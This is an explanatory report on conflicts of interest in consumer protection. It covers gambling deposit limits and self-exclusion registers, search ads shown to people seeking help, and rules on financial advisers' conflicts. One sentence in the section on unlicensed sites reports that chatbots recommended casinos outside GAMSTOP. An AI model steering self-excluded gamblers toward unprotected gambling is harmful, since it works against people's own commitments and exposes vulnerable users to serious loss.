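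The number of taps doesn't explain the difference either, since Netflix viewers without autoplay could continue with a single press. But they had to make that choice after every episode, when the story had reached a natural break, and if they did nothing, the viewing stopped. TikTok's prompt interrupts a stream of short videos that has no obvious end.

For the same reason, the Netflix result may not apply to feeds. People on TikTok already swipe from one video to the next, so requiring an action for each video would change little. A feed would need a new stopping point, such as an end to recommendations after a certain number of videos. Neither TikTok's test nor the Netflix experiment included one.

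For people who expect to change their minds at night, a wait or a firm block, which some participants in *Digital Addiction* had, helps more than a reminder. Meta's proposed cap would be firm and on by default, so it could help teenagers who would never have looked for a limit. For adults, an app could ask new users to choose a daily limit when they sign up and delay any later increase until the following day. Users would still make the choice, but the owner would probably lose far more viewing than it does with a reminder.

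## What has gambling shown about limits and self-exclusion?

A gambling operator's revenue is the money its customers lose, so any money a limit saves them reduces that revenue by the same amount. This conflict of interest is more direct than the one at TikTok or Netflix, and researchers have studied it for longer. Several randomized trials have tested deposit limits on real customers.

A deposit limit is a cap gamblers set on how much they can pay into a betting account in a given period. A lower cap doesn't necessarily reduce their losses. Someone who pays in £20 a week will lose just as much with a cap of £50 as with one of £500, so a redesign could halve the average limit without saving anyone any money.

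### Two trials at bet365

In early 2020 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioural science to public policy, ran a trial with bet365, one of Britain's largest online gambling operators. At the time, customers chose a deposit limit from a menu that went up to £100,000. The researchers suspected that such high figures act as anchors, drawing people's choices towards them.

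Researchers invited 45,000 gambling customers who had no limit to set one, and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of the page. Only 1,731, or about 4%, set a limit.

| Version of the page | People who set a limit | Median limit per day | Estimated effect on limits | Estimated effect on their deposits over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu up to £100,000 | 604 | £14.30 | – | – |
| Menu up to £250 | 556 | £8.30 | 45% lower | 4.4% lower, could be chance |
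| Empty box to type in | 571 | £7.10 | 46% lower | 18% lower, could be chance |

Removing the high figures clearly lowered the limits people set, but it may not have lowered their deposits. The trial would have needed about 9,750 people with limits, more than five times as many as it had, to reliably detect an 18% fall in deposits. The researchers found no clear difference in deposits across all 43,002 customers with usable records, most of whom never set a limit.

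Many of the limits were probably too loose to matter. The median customer in the trial deposited £100 over 30 days, and even the lowest median limit in the table would have allowed £213. Roughly one in six people who set a limit removed it within a month, and they tended to be the people losing the most. They lost an average of £248 in that time, compared with £79 for people who kept their limits.

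The Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021) reports a second trial, with 23,592 bet365 customers. One group saw the usual page. Another could also write the advice they would give to someone setting a limit, and a third could pick a reason for setting their own. Customers who did either later received their advice or reason by text message.

The additions reduced the share of people who set a limit, from 4.4% with the usual page to 3.6% with the advice and 2.9% with the reasons. Deposits over the next 30 days barely differed between the groups. The researchers called the additions commitment devices, but they made it no harder or costlier for anyone to break a plan. A financial penalty would have, but the trial couldn't include one. The result therefore provides little evidence about firm limits, though it suggests that asking people to do more when they set a limit puts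 some of them off.

The researchers had wanted to include new customers, about half of whom set a limit when they join, according to bet365. They also wanted to send emails that linked straight to the limiting tool and to remind people as they approached their limit. In each case, bet365 cited technical difficulties. These may have been real, but they left the trials with fewer limits to study and weaker reminders.

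### Asking new customers

A Finnish trial, *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019), followed 4,328 new customers of a publicly governed gambling site in the Åland Islands, who mostly played slot games. The site randomly varied when it asked them to set a deposit limit. Of those asked during registration, 45% set one, compared with 39% of those asked just before their first deposit and 22% of those asked just after it. Without a prompt, only 6.5% found the tool and used it.

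Even so, customers who saw a prompt didn't clearly lose less over the next 90 days, and neither did the most active tenth of them. Loose limits can't fully explain this, because 47% of the people who set a limit during registration hit it at least once. They could deposit again when the week or month ended, or gamble on other sites, which the trial didn't track.

The limits may still have helped the people who set them. Most people who saw a prompt set no limit, and the prompts led about 29 more people in every 100 to set one. If the limits had cut those people's losses by a fifth, the average loss across everyone who saw a prompt would have fallen by about 6%, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

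Ivanova and colleagues also found that using the tool can be a warning sign. Among customers who saw no prompt, those who set a limit lost more than those who didn't. People who raised or removed a limit lost more than people who left theirs alone. An operator could use these signs to find customers who need help, but the same signs would identify some of its most profitable customers.

Heirene and Gainsbury, in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, tested messages on customers of four Australian betting sites in October 2019. The sites had recently had to ask every customer to set a limit or decline one, so most people in the trial had already declined. Six groups received a message, by email or inside their account, that described the limit-setting tool, said that most users found it helpful, or recommended it as a way to manage spending. A seventh group received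 no message.

The analysis covered 26,560 customers. Of the 22,743 who were sent a message, 161 (0.71%) set a limit within five days, compared with 0.08% of the others. The rate was about nine times as high among customers who were sent a message, but it was still below 1%. Neither the wording of the message nor the means of delivery clearly made a difference.

The study also reports that people who set limits went on to lose less. Among customers who had lost about A$527 in the previous 90 days, those who set a limit cut their losses by about A$272 more than those who didn't. For people who had lost nearly A$1,000 or more, the difference was unclear, partly because the sample contained few of them.

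Unlike the test of the messages, this comparison wasn't randomized. Someone who has decided to gamble less may set a limit and cut down for the same reason, so the drop in gambling could be due to the decision rather than the limit. The study's data also couldn't show whether people had moved their betting elsewhere. Responsible Wagering Australia, an industry body, paid for part of the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

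### Three more steps than a bet

Researchers for the Behavioural Insights Team opened accounts on ten of Britain's most popular gambling sites, placed bets, set up limiting tools and tried to leave. Their *Behavioural Risk Audit of Gambling Operator Platforms* (2022) found that placing a bet took an average of 4.5 steps, while setting a deposit limit took 7.5.

Counting steps is a crude measure, because some tools required users to contact customer service, which is a bigger obstacle than several taps. The audit also found that six of the ten sites displayed promotions on the pages about limiting tools. A reminder of how long people had been playing could appear every 15 minutes, but the default was four hours, the longest option. Six sites required users to contact customer support to close an account, and seven made it easy to reopen an account or never fully closed it.

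Only five of the ten sites let customers type a deposit limit into an empty box more than a year after the first bet365 trial's results came out. A text box is one of the simplest things to build on a web page, so technical difficulty is a weak excuse for the other five.

Removing steps from setting up gambling limits may not reduce gambling. In trials by the Behavioural Insights Team, a direct link in an email raised the number of people using limiting tools by 23%. Making the tools easier to set up, however, had no measurable effect on how much people gambled.

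### Britain's rules on deposit limits

Since October 31, 2025, British operators have had to prompt customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit, according to Focus Gaming News' *New Gambling Commission measures on player deposits to come in to force*. In the Finnish trial, a prompt before the first deposit led 39% of people to set a limit.

A second set of rules deals with what counts as a deposit limit. Suppose a customer with a weekly limit of £100 pays in £100, withdraws £80 and then wants to pay in again. A gross limit counts every deposit, so the customer has to wait until the following week. A net limit subtracts withdrawals, so the customer can pay in another £80 immediately. Some operators had stopped offering gross limits.

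The British Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* (2025) requires operators to offer gross limits, display them at least as prominently as other kinds, and use the name "deposit limit" for nothing else. The Commission had proposed making gross limits the default but concluded that it did not have enough evidence. Its *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026) explains that it moved the starting date from June to September 30, 2026, to give operators more time for technical work.

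Customers who want to raise a limit must wait 24 hours. The Commission considered extending this to seven days but decided that a longer wait might discourage people from setting limits at all. The Finnish site already had a seven-day wait, and 45% of the people it asked during registration still set a limit, although they may not have known about the wait. A 24-hour delay also may not help people with present bias, because a higher limit requested at midnight takes effect at midnight the next day, when they may be just as tempted.

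Customers still choose the size of their own limit. Based on the trials, the rules will probably do more to increase the number of people with limits than to reduce losses.

### Who pays for the research

GambleAware, a charity that depended mainly on voluntary donations from gambling companies, funded the bet365 trials. A company that disliked the charity's research could give less.

In April 2025 Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary funding of research, prevention and treatment with a statutory levy. Online operators pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, and other licensed operators pay lower rates. Public bodies distribute the money, so companies can no longer influence the research by threatening to withhold funding.

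The levy doesn't give researchers access to customers, however. bet365, not GambleAware, decided who could take part in the trials and what the invitations could contain. The Behavioural Insights Team recommended requiring operators to take part in independent evaluations. Without such a rule, publicly funded researchers may still have to accept whatever test an operator is willing to run.

### How self-exclusion works

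A person who excludes themselves from a single gambling operator loses access to their account, and the operator should stop sending them promotions and reject any new account in their name. But the person can join a competitor within minutes. The operator then loses the customer without protecting them, so it has little commercial reason to make exclusion easy.

A national register solves this by applying one request to every licensed operator. GAMSTOP, the British register for online gambling, works as follows:

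1. A person gives GAMSTOP their name, date of birth and contact details. They choose an exclusion of six months, one year, five years, or five years with automatic renewal, according to Lottery Daily's *Gamstop hits all targets since inception as charity prepares for new chapter* (2025).
2. When someone tries to open an account or log in, the gambling site checks their details against the register.
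3. If the details match, the site must refuse to let the person gamble. This applies to every online operator with a licence from the Gambling Commission.
4. The person cannot cancel the exclusion before the chosen period ends.

Self-exclusion from all licensed operators is a much stronger commitment device than a deposit limit, because the customer can't undo it on impulse and no single operator controls it. Operators also lose less by cooperating when their licensed competitors have to refuse the same person.

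Gamstop (2026) reported that 614,738 people were excluding themselves from gambling through GAMSTOP in July 2026, more than half of them for five years. New registrations in the first half of the year were 16% higher than a year earlier. Among younger users, 38% had chosen a six-month exclusion, which GAMSTOP takes as a sign that they use self-exclusion to prevent problems.

British betting shops have their own self-exclusion scheme, so someone who has excluded themselves from gambling websites has to join it separately to be excluded from the shops. The scheme covers around 6,000 shops but had only about 9,000 people on its register in January 2026, according to SBC News (2026). Until that month people had to join by phone, but they can now join online. The longest exclusion is 18 months.

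Sweden's gambling regulator runs a single register, Spelpaus, that covers both licensed websites and venues where gamblers have to identify themselves. People can exclude themselves for one, three or six months, or indefinitely with a minimum of a year. The single register is better for someone who would otherwise go from a blocked website to a betting shop, and the one-month option may appeal to people who would hesitate to give up gambling for six months. But people who choose a shorter exclusion can also return to gambling sooner, and a register of licensed operators can't control unlicensed sites.

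### Evaluations and breaches

People who use GAMSTOP generally say that it helps. In a survey of more than 3,300 users by the research agency Sonnet, 82% said they had stopped or reduced their gambling since registering, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP nets 'best outcomes' in independent evaluation of self-exclusion* (2021). In a later evaluation by the research company Ipsos, 74% of users were satisfied, and users reported less harm to their health, finances and relationships, according to Gamstop (2024). Ipsos concluded that people seeking a lasting change benefited most, according to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*.

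These surveys are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the improvement GAMSTOP caused. People tend to register when their gambling is at its worst, and some would have cut down anyway. People who have relapsed may also be less willing to answer a survey.

GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) examines a combination of GAMSTOP, counselling and Gamban, an app that blocks gambling sites on a person's devices. Combining them makes sense because blocking software doesn't need a gambling site's cooperation. But GamCare is a partner in the programme it evaluated, and part of the evidence comes from Gamban's survey of its own users about the effects they perceived.

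The Department of Infrastructure's *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (2026) found that only 2% of people who joined Australia's self-exclusion register ended their exclusion early, and that almost 40% had chosen a lifetime ban, according to Shepparton News. In the Finnish trial, about a third of people with deposit limits raised or removed them within 90 days. People who join an exclusion register are probably more determined to stop, which would explain some of the difference.

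Exclusion is harder to enforce in betting shops than online, because a website can check every customer automatically, while shop staff have to recognize a person who may be paying in cash. *Kent Bookies Let Self-Excluded Reporter Bet, Probe Finds* (2026) describes an undercover test by the news site KentOnline in and around Canterbury. All nine shops accepted bets from a reporter who had excluded himself. After he reported the breaches, six of the shops accepted his bets again.

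One man's visits to nine shops can't establish a national failure rate, but the six repeat breaches are hard to explain as occasional lapses. A shop that fails to recognize an excluded customer takes their money, so it has less incentive to improve than if every mistake cost it something.

The coroner at the inquest into Gareth Evans's death found that the bookmaker William Hill had not done enough to intervene in his gambling at its shops in 2021, according to *Inquest into the death of 40-year-old Gareth Evans finds gambling caused him* by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented his family. She was also concerned that the industry had no standard way of controlling customers' gambling in shops.

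### Gambling that the register doesn't cover

GAMSTOP can't bind sites that have no British licence. Oliver Long, who had a gambling disorder, had excluded himself from licensed sites but later gambled heavily on unlicensed ones. He took his own life in February 2024. *Oliver Long* (Bradford, 2026), the coroner's report to the government and the Gambling Commission, warns that people may not realize they are using an unlicensed site, especially if they found it through an advertisement on a service they trust. Such a site may also lack limits and other protections.

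Some of these sites use the phrase "not on GAMSTOP" to attract people through search engines, according to Leigh Day, which also represented Long's family. The chatbots that recommended casinos outside GAMSTOP gave people another way to find them. People who have excluded themselves are promising customers for the owner of such a site, because they want to gamble and licensed competitors have to turn them away.

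The register also leaves out some legal gambling. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Coroner Flags GamStop's Exemption for National Lottery Draws After a Gambling-Related Death* that, in October 2026, a senior coroner told the Gambling Commission that people on GAMSTOP could still enter National Lottery draws online. The coroner asked the Commission to bring the draws into the scheme, according to *Coroner Urges National Lottery To Join GAMSTOP* (2026).

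A weekly draw is slower than a slot game and may be less risky for most people. But GambleAware estimates that 600,000 people with gambling problems play the main draw, more than play any other gambling product. Someone who has tried to give up gambling may also not want an exception for a product that the authorities consider mild.

Allwyn, which operates the UK National Lottery, says that it directs players to support services and contributes £1.6 million a year to research, treatment and prevention. It also points out that the lottery has raised £50 billion for good causes since 1994, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK National Lottery should comply with industry responsible gambling measures, charity says*. That money does a lot of good, but charities and other public projects lose income when people play less, so the conflict of interest extends beyond the company.

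Casino-style games in app stores are outside the register too, since they don't need a gambling licence.

### Advertisements on searches for help

On June 18, 2026, someone searched the web for "help with gambling" and saw an ad for a list of the "UK's Top 10 Casino Sites", with "Fast Signups & Mega Bonuses". They complained to the Advertising Standards Authority, Britain's advertising regulator, which ruled that the ad was irresponsible because a person making that search was probably looking for support.

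The advertiser was Smart Gravity, an affiliate company with a casino comparison website. It replied that it had no commercial interest in reaching people who wanted help, and that it kept a list of words meant to block its advertisements from their searches. But it also used broad matching, which means an advertisement can appear on searches that are related to its keywords but don't contain them. The ASA decided that the blocking list was not a strong enough safeguard against this.

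Smart Gravity's account is plausible, since a person looking for help is a less promising customer than one looking for a casino. The problem can arise without deliberate targeting, because software that matches advertisements to topics can easily classify a search for help with gambling like any other search about gambling.

The ASA held only Smart Gravity responsible, not Microsoft Advertising, which had supplied the advertisement, or any casino. It told Smart Gravity not to show the advertisement on that search again. Search engines usually charge for each click, so Microsoft would have earned money from a click. An affiliate typically earns a commission when a visitor joins a casino, and the casino then earns whatever that visitor loses. The ruling doesn't say whether anyone clicked.

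Holding the advertiser responsible gives it a reason to choose its keywords more carefully, but after a ruling against one affiliate, another can still advertise on the same searches. Microsoft can better prevent the problem because it sees every search and could refuse all gambling advertisements on requests for help. OpenAI's ban on advertising near sensitive subjects in ChatGPT is closer to a solution, though it also depends on software recognizing what a person is asking for.

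### Do limits drive gamblers to illegal sites?

The gambling industry often argues that too many restrictions on licensed sites will drive customers to illegal ones, where they have no protection. Opponents of gross deposit limits argued to the Gambling Commission that customers who had reached a gross limit might avoid withdrawing their winnings because they couldn't pay the money back in. Some said this restriction could push people towards the black market.

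The Commission's own evidence supports one part of the argument, that people who can't gamble on licensed sites sometimes move to illegal ones. In January 2026, the Commission's executive director, Tim Miller, told the inquest into Long's death that illegal sites were "deliberately seeking to target people who are already experiencing harm" and promoted themselves as a way around GAMSTOP, according to Sky News' *'They stole from Ollie'* (2026).

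But Miller was describing people whom illegal sites pursued after they had excluded themselves. That doesn't show that a deposit limit or a 24-hour wait drives away ordinary customers. Such pursuit is also a reason to act against illegal sites and their advertising. Weakening the protections on licensed sites wouldn't have helped Long keep to his decision.

The Finnish trial gives a little evidence against the argument, at least for mild measures. The group that had to consider a limit during registration had 1,098 slot players, and the group that saw no prompt had 1,065, so the prompt doesn't seem to have put people off joining. A compulsory low limit could have a different effect, because customers couldn't ignore it.

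A limit may do more good than harm even if it drives some people to illegal sites. As an invented example, suppose a firm limit affects 100 customers. Ninety of them lose £50 a month less, while ten move to an illegal site and lose £200 a month more. As a group, they lose £2,500 a month less. If the ten instead lose £500 a month more each, the group is £500 a month worse off. The total also doesn't show who bears the loss, and the people who move may be those with the most serious problems.

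Licensed operators' records alone can't show whether a customer has stopped gambling or moved to an illegal site, but bank records could. According to Leigh Day, Long's bank statements showed intensive gambling on unlicensed sites until shortly before his death. With customers' consent, researchers could compare payments to such sites before and after a new limit takes effect.

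## Which rules on financial advisers' conflicts protected clients?

Financial advisers sometimes face questions similar to a limiting request. Suppose an adviser manages $500,000 for a client and charges 1% a year, or $5,000. The client asks whether to withdraw $200,000 to pay off a mortgage. If the adviser says yes and the client does it, the adviser's annual fee falls by $2,000, to $3,000.

The client may not be able to tell whether the answer was honest. Suppose the mortgage charges 6% and the adviser expects the investments to earn 6.5%, or 5.5% after the adviser's fee. Paying off the mortgage saves a certain 6%, so staying invested would leave the client about $1,000 a year worse off before tax. The adviser could make staying invested look slightly better, without saying anything false, by comparing 6.5% with 6% and leaving out the fee.

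Regulators have tried several ways of protecting clients in this position, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Telling the client about the conflict

Under a disclosure rule, the adviser would have to say, "I will earn $2,000 less a year if you pay off your mortgage," and the client would decide how far to trust the advice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes some form of disclosure. Disclosure helps only if clients know how much to discount the advice and the advice doesn't get worse.

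Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found problems with both. Cain describes their experiment in detail in a dissertation of the same name. In it, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students played either advisers or clients, and the clients guessed the value of the coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Clients read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

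Clients earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers were paid on the same terms, so their interests matched the client's. The others earned more when the client guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Only some clients of these conflicted advisers saw a note, in large bold type, explaining how the adviser earned money.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
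|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings from the client's guess | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

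Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Clients who knew about the conflict seemed to trust the advice less, since the gap between the advisers' suggestions and the clients' guesses grew by about $2.50, although that change could be due to chance. But the suggestions rose by $4, so the extra caution didn't make up for the worse advice. The clients' errors clearly grew, while the changes in earnings were less certain.

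Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the exaggeration and explored them further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may have expected clients to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt it was fairer to mislead clients who had been warned.

One weakness of the coin experiment is that people tended to underestimate the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes brought clients closer to the truth. An undisclosed conflict did them almost no harm. Clients who knew about the conflict guessed almost exactly right on average, but their guesses were so scattered that their typical error was larger.

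A follow-up with 261 people used something easier to judge, the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each client kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose their pay and $255,394 when they did. Clients discounted the disclosed advice significantly, which helped them, but they started from a figure about $19,000 higher.

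Even a blunt warning may not stop a misleading number from influencing someone. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as "What is the population of the United States?" after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push them in a particular direction. The suggestions influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no clear difference. A chart of what $200,000 might grow to could influence a client in the same way, even with a warning.

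### When disclosure helps

Disclosure can work better if advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled in. Clients saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate the total from that sample and the adviser's suggestion. Clients earned $5 if they came within ten dots of the correct total, while advisers earned $10 if the client guessed at least 100 too high.

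In an experiment with 97 pairs of advisers and clients estimating numbers of dots, the advisers had a conflict of interest they couldn't avoid. Their suggestions were 29 dots too high on average when the conflict was hidden and 92 too high when they had to disclose it. Clients reported less trust after disclosure, but their estimates rose from 14 dots too high to 100 too high, and their average earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.65.

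In the next experiment, advisers could instead choose to earn $5 when the client was accurate. Of the advisers who didn't have to disclose a conflict, 63% chose the conflicted payment, compared with 33% of those who did. The average suggestion was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the share of clients who got within ten dots rose from 14% to 35%. Disclosure helped these clients mainly because it led fewer advisers to choose the conflicted payment.

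Advisers who rejected the conflicted payment earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. Most of those who rejected it gave ethical reasons. In a further experiment with 248 advisers, voluntary disclosure worked almost as well as compulsory disclosure. Without disclosure, 39% accepted the conflict, compared with 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. But clients in the voluntary group were told when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, which seldom happens outside a laboratory.

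An adviser who charges 1% of assets can't avoid the conflict once the client asks about the mortgage. Charging an hourly rate or a flat annual fee from the start would avoid it. A disclosure rule might encourage some advisers to do this, but an employee whose firm sells only percentage-fee accounts doesn't have that choice.

Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure tends to look effective in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Advice is harder to discount when the adviser sincerely believes in staying invested. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, find that disclosure rules may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients and care about their reputation. But a client who kept a mortgage on an adviser's recommendation may not know for many years whether the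 advice was good.

### What advisers told clients who were already doing well

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained actors to advisers as prospective clients to see how advisers behave with real business at stake. Some of the portfolios the actors presented reflected a mistake that suited the adviser financially, such as buying whatever had recently gone up, which leads to more trading. Others ran against the adviser's interests, such as a well-diversified portfolio of index funds with very low fees.

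Advisers generally failed to correct clients' mistakes and often reinforced mistakes that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio and the best advice was probably to leave it alone.

The study resembles a paired test of an AI assistant because the actors varied the client's situation and compared the answers. It is stronger evidence than customer satisfaction, since a client who swapped an index fund for an expensive one might have left the meeting happy. But it doesn't show how much of the bad advice was deliberate. Advisers may believe in the funds they sell, and a rule aimed only at dishonesty would miss those who do.

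The mortgage question would probably be a harder test of an adviser's independence, because a client who pays off a mortgage takes $200,000 away, while one who switches funds still has $500,000 for someone to manage.

### Britain's ban on commissions

At the start of 2013, Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommended. Before then, a fund company could pay the adviser who sold its product, and the client covered the cost through the product's charges. The reform, called the Retail Distribution Review, requires advisers to charge clients an agreed fee instead. It also raised the minimum qualifications for advisers.

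Two years later, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published an evaluation. It found that advisers had become less likely to favour products because of what those products paid them, according to Investment Executive. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that companies that had paid little or no commission could compete on more equal terms, but that adviser charges had probably risen for at least some clients.

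The main worry was that small savers would lose access to advice. If a plan takes £1,000 of an adviser's time, the fee is 0.2% of a £500,000 portfolio but 10% of a £10,000 one. Someone with £10,000 might once have paid through a product's charges without noticing, and might now see the fee and go without advice.

The evidence is mixed on whether the ban drove people away from financial advice. In 2014 the FCA found "little evidence" that advice had become much less available, but it accepted that some clients had seen its true cost and decided it wasn't worth the money, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA concedes RDR has led clients to question value of advice*. By 2020 about 8% of British adults (4.1 million) had received financial advice, up from 6% (3.1 million) in 2017, according to Financial Reporter's *Progress in adviser market moving at a 'glacial pace' following FCA reviews*.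 But this comparison starts four years after the ban, so it can't show how many people the ban drove away. It is also hard to tell from the total how people with small savings were affected.

King reports in *FCA warns of 'significant price clustering'* that firms had settled on similar services and prices, that this affected how many people sought advice, and that 90% of clients received ongoing advice. Someone who wants a single answer about a mortgage may therefore struggle to buy only that.

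The ban also doesn't affect the $2,000 in the mortgage example, because the 1% fee is legal when the client pays it rather than a fund company. The adviser no longer has a reason to prefer one fund over another but still has a reason to keep the client's money invested. The European Union's rules don't remove that second incentive either. Since 2018 they have barred advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commissions. Other advisers may keep a commission if it improves the service and doesn't prevent them from acting in the client's best interest.

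### The same fee for yes and no

Britain dealt more directly with this kind of conflict in pensions. Workers with a defined benefit pension, which guarantees an income for life, can give it up for a lump sum in a pension pot that they invest themselves. They must take advice first if the guaranteed benefits are worth more than £30,000. Many advisers used contingent charging, which meant they charged only if the client went ahead, so they earned nothing when they advised a client to keep the guaranteed pension and the client did so.

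At firms that used contingent charging, where the fee depended on the client transferring their pension, 68.25% of clients transferred, compared with 27.97% at other firms. MoneyAge's *FOI request highlights impact of contingent charging on DB pension transfers* reports these figures, which the consultancy LCP obtained from the FCA. Some of the gap may exist because clients who had already decided to transfer had less reason to mind such a fee.

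In October 2020 the FCA banned contingent charging, with exceptions for people in certain personal circumstances. Advisers had to charge the same whether or not the client transferred their pension. Under a similar rule, the client in the mortgage example would pay the same fee, say $1,500, whatever the adviser recommended.

Far fewer people transferred after the ban. In the year before it, 58,956 people received advice and 32,452 transferred, according to Financial Planning Today. In 2023–24, 9,239 received advice and 3,981 transferred. The share of advised people who transferred fell from about 55% to 43%, but nearly all of the fall in transfers came from fewer people getting advice. Had the share stayed at 55%, there would still have been only about 5,100 transfers in 2023–24.

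The ban was only one reason firms stopped giving this advice. In their evaluation, *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, FCA economists Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025) also point to closer supervision, more expensive insurance for advisers, and rising interest rates, which reduced the lump sums on offer. They estimate that the ban led about 129 firms to stop within a year of its announcement, and 195 by September 2022, but they don't regard the estimates as conclusive.

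The FCA had expected the average fee for clients who transferred to fall by £2,500 to £3,500. Instead, the fee for people advised to transfer rose from about £5,500 to £6,900 in the two years before the ban and ended the study period at £7,100. Adjusted for inflation, the fee fell somewhat after October 2020. People advised not to transfer paid more than before, as the FCA intended, because many had previously paid nothing.

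The FCA softened the effect by letting firms offer "abridged advice", a cheaper, shorter assessment that can end in a recommendation not to transfer. Clients who received that recommendation paid between £600 and £900 on average, and many others got the assessment free. Some people still complained that they couldn't find an adviser, or objected to needing one.

Bridger and colleagues did not measure whether the advice became more suitable, because the FCA judged that checking would cost too much. Some people who kept a guaranteed pension because no adviser would see them may have been protected from a bad decision, but others may have had good reasons to transfer and been unable to.

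The equal fee also left part of the conflict in place. After a transfer, the client has money that an adviser can manage for a percentage fee, possibly for 20 or 30 years of retirement. The FCA tried to reduce this incentive by making advisers consider the client's workplace pension, which usually needs less ongoing advice. More people moved their money there, but they remained a small part of the market. In the mortgage example too, an adviser paid a flat $1,500 for the answer would still stand to lose $2,000 a year afterwards.

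### A duty to put the client first

A fiduciary duty leaves the $2,000 incentive in place but makes acting on it unlawful. Investment advisers in the United States owe this duty under a 1940 law. It covers the whole relationship with the client and includes a duty of loyalty, which requires advisers to put the client's interest before their own. The adviser in the mortgage example may still charge 1%, but has to disclose the conflict fully, obtain the client's informed consent and recommend repayment if that is better for the client.

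Brokers, who usually earn money when a client buys or sells, follow a different rule, Regulation Best Interest, which has been in force since June 2020. When recommending something to a retail customer, a broker must act in the customer's best interest and not put the broker's own interest ahead. Firms must disclose conflicts, limit some of the incentives they give their staff, and end sales contests for particular investments. But a broker generally has no duty to monitor the account after making a recommendation. If interest rates changed a year later and repaying the mortgage became the better choice, an adviser hired to manage the account might have to raise the subject, while a broker might not.

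The best evidence on fiduciary duty comes from annuities, contracts that insurers sell to provide savings or income for retirement. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) studies individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out later. It compares what firms sold in states whose courts impose a fiduciary duty on brokers with what they sold in states whose courts don't.

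The duty raised the risk-adjusted returns of the products clients bought by 0.25 percentage points. On $200,000, that would be worth about $500 in a year. It also reduced market entry by affected firms by 16%, which left clients with fewer sellers to choose from.

Those two results could be connected in different ways. A fiduciary duty imposes fixed costs, such as lawyers and compliance staff, which a firm pays regardless of the quality of its advice. It also makes bad advice more expensive, since clients can sue over it. If only the fixed costs mattered, any improvement in quality would depend on which firms could afford them. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found that both mattered, so the duty did discourage bad advice directly.

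In the model's simulations, each further increase in the strictness of a fiduciary duty improved the quality of advice. This weakens an objection opponents often raise, that a strict duty would drive out good advisers and leave clients worse off. But the result covers only the advice people receive, not what happens to those who can no longer find an adviser. The study also doesn't measure the effects of Regulation Best Interest, which demands less of brokers than a full fiduciary duty.

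### Schwab's free robo-adviser

A robo-adviser is software that chooses and manages a client's investments. The firm that designs it can build a conflict of interest into the client's portfolio, even though the software itself earns no commission.

Charles Schwab, a large American brokerage, offered a robo-adviser called Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. Unlike most competitors, Schwab charged no advisory fee, but it required clients to keep a set amount in cash, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022). From March 2015 to November 2018, cash made up 6% to 29.4% of clients' portfolios, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and earned more in interest than it paid the clients.

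Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash and that the service sought optimal returns. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment firms, found that Schwab's own data showed the cash would cause clients to earn less for the same risk under most market conditions. Schwab had set the amount of cash to make up for charging no fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022).

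A client could easily overlook this cost because it never appears on a bill. If a $100,000 portfolio holds 10% in cash and the other investments earn five percentage points more, the client ends the year with $500 less than if that cash had been invested too. A user could similarly overlook the minutes that a better time limit would have saved.

In June 2022 Schwab agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. According to LexBlog, almost $46 million of this was profit that Schwab had to give up, $135 million was a penalty and the rest was interest. The money was to go to the affected investors. The penalty was about three times the profit, which gives other firms a reason not to copy the arrangement if they expect to get caught.

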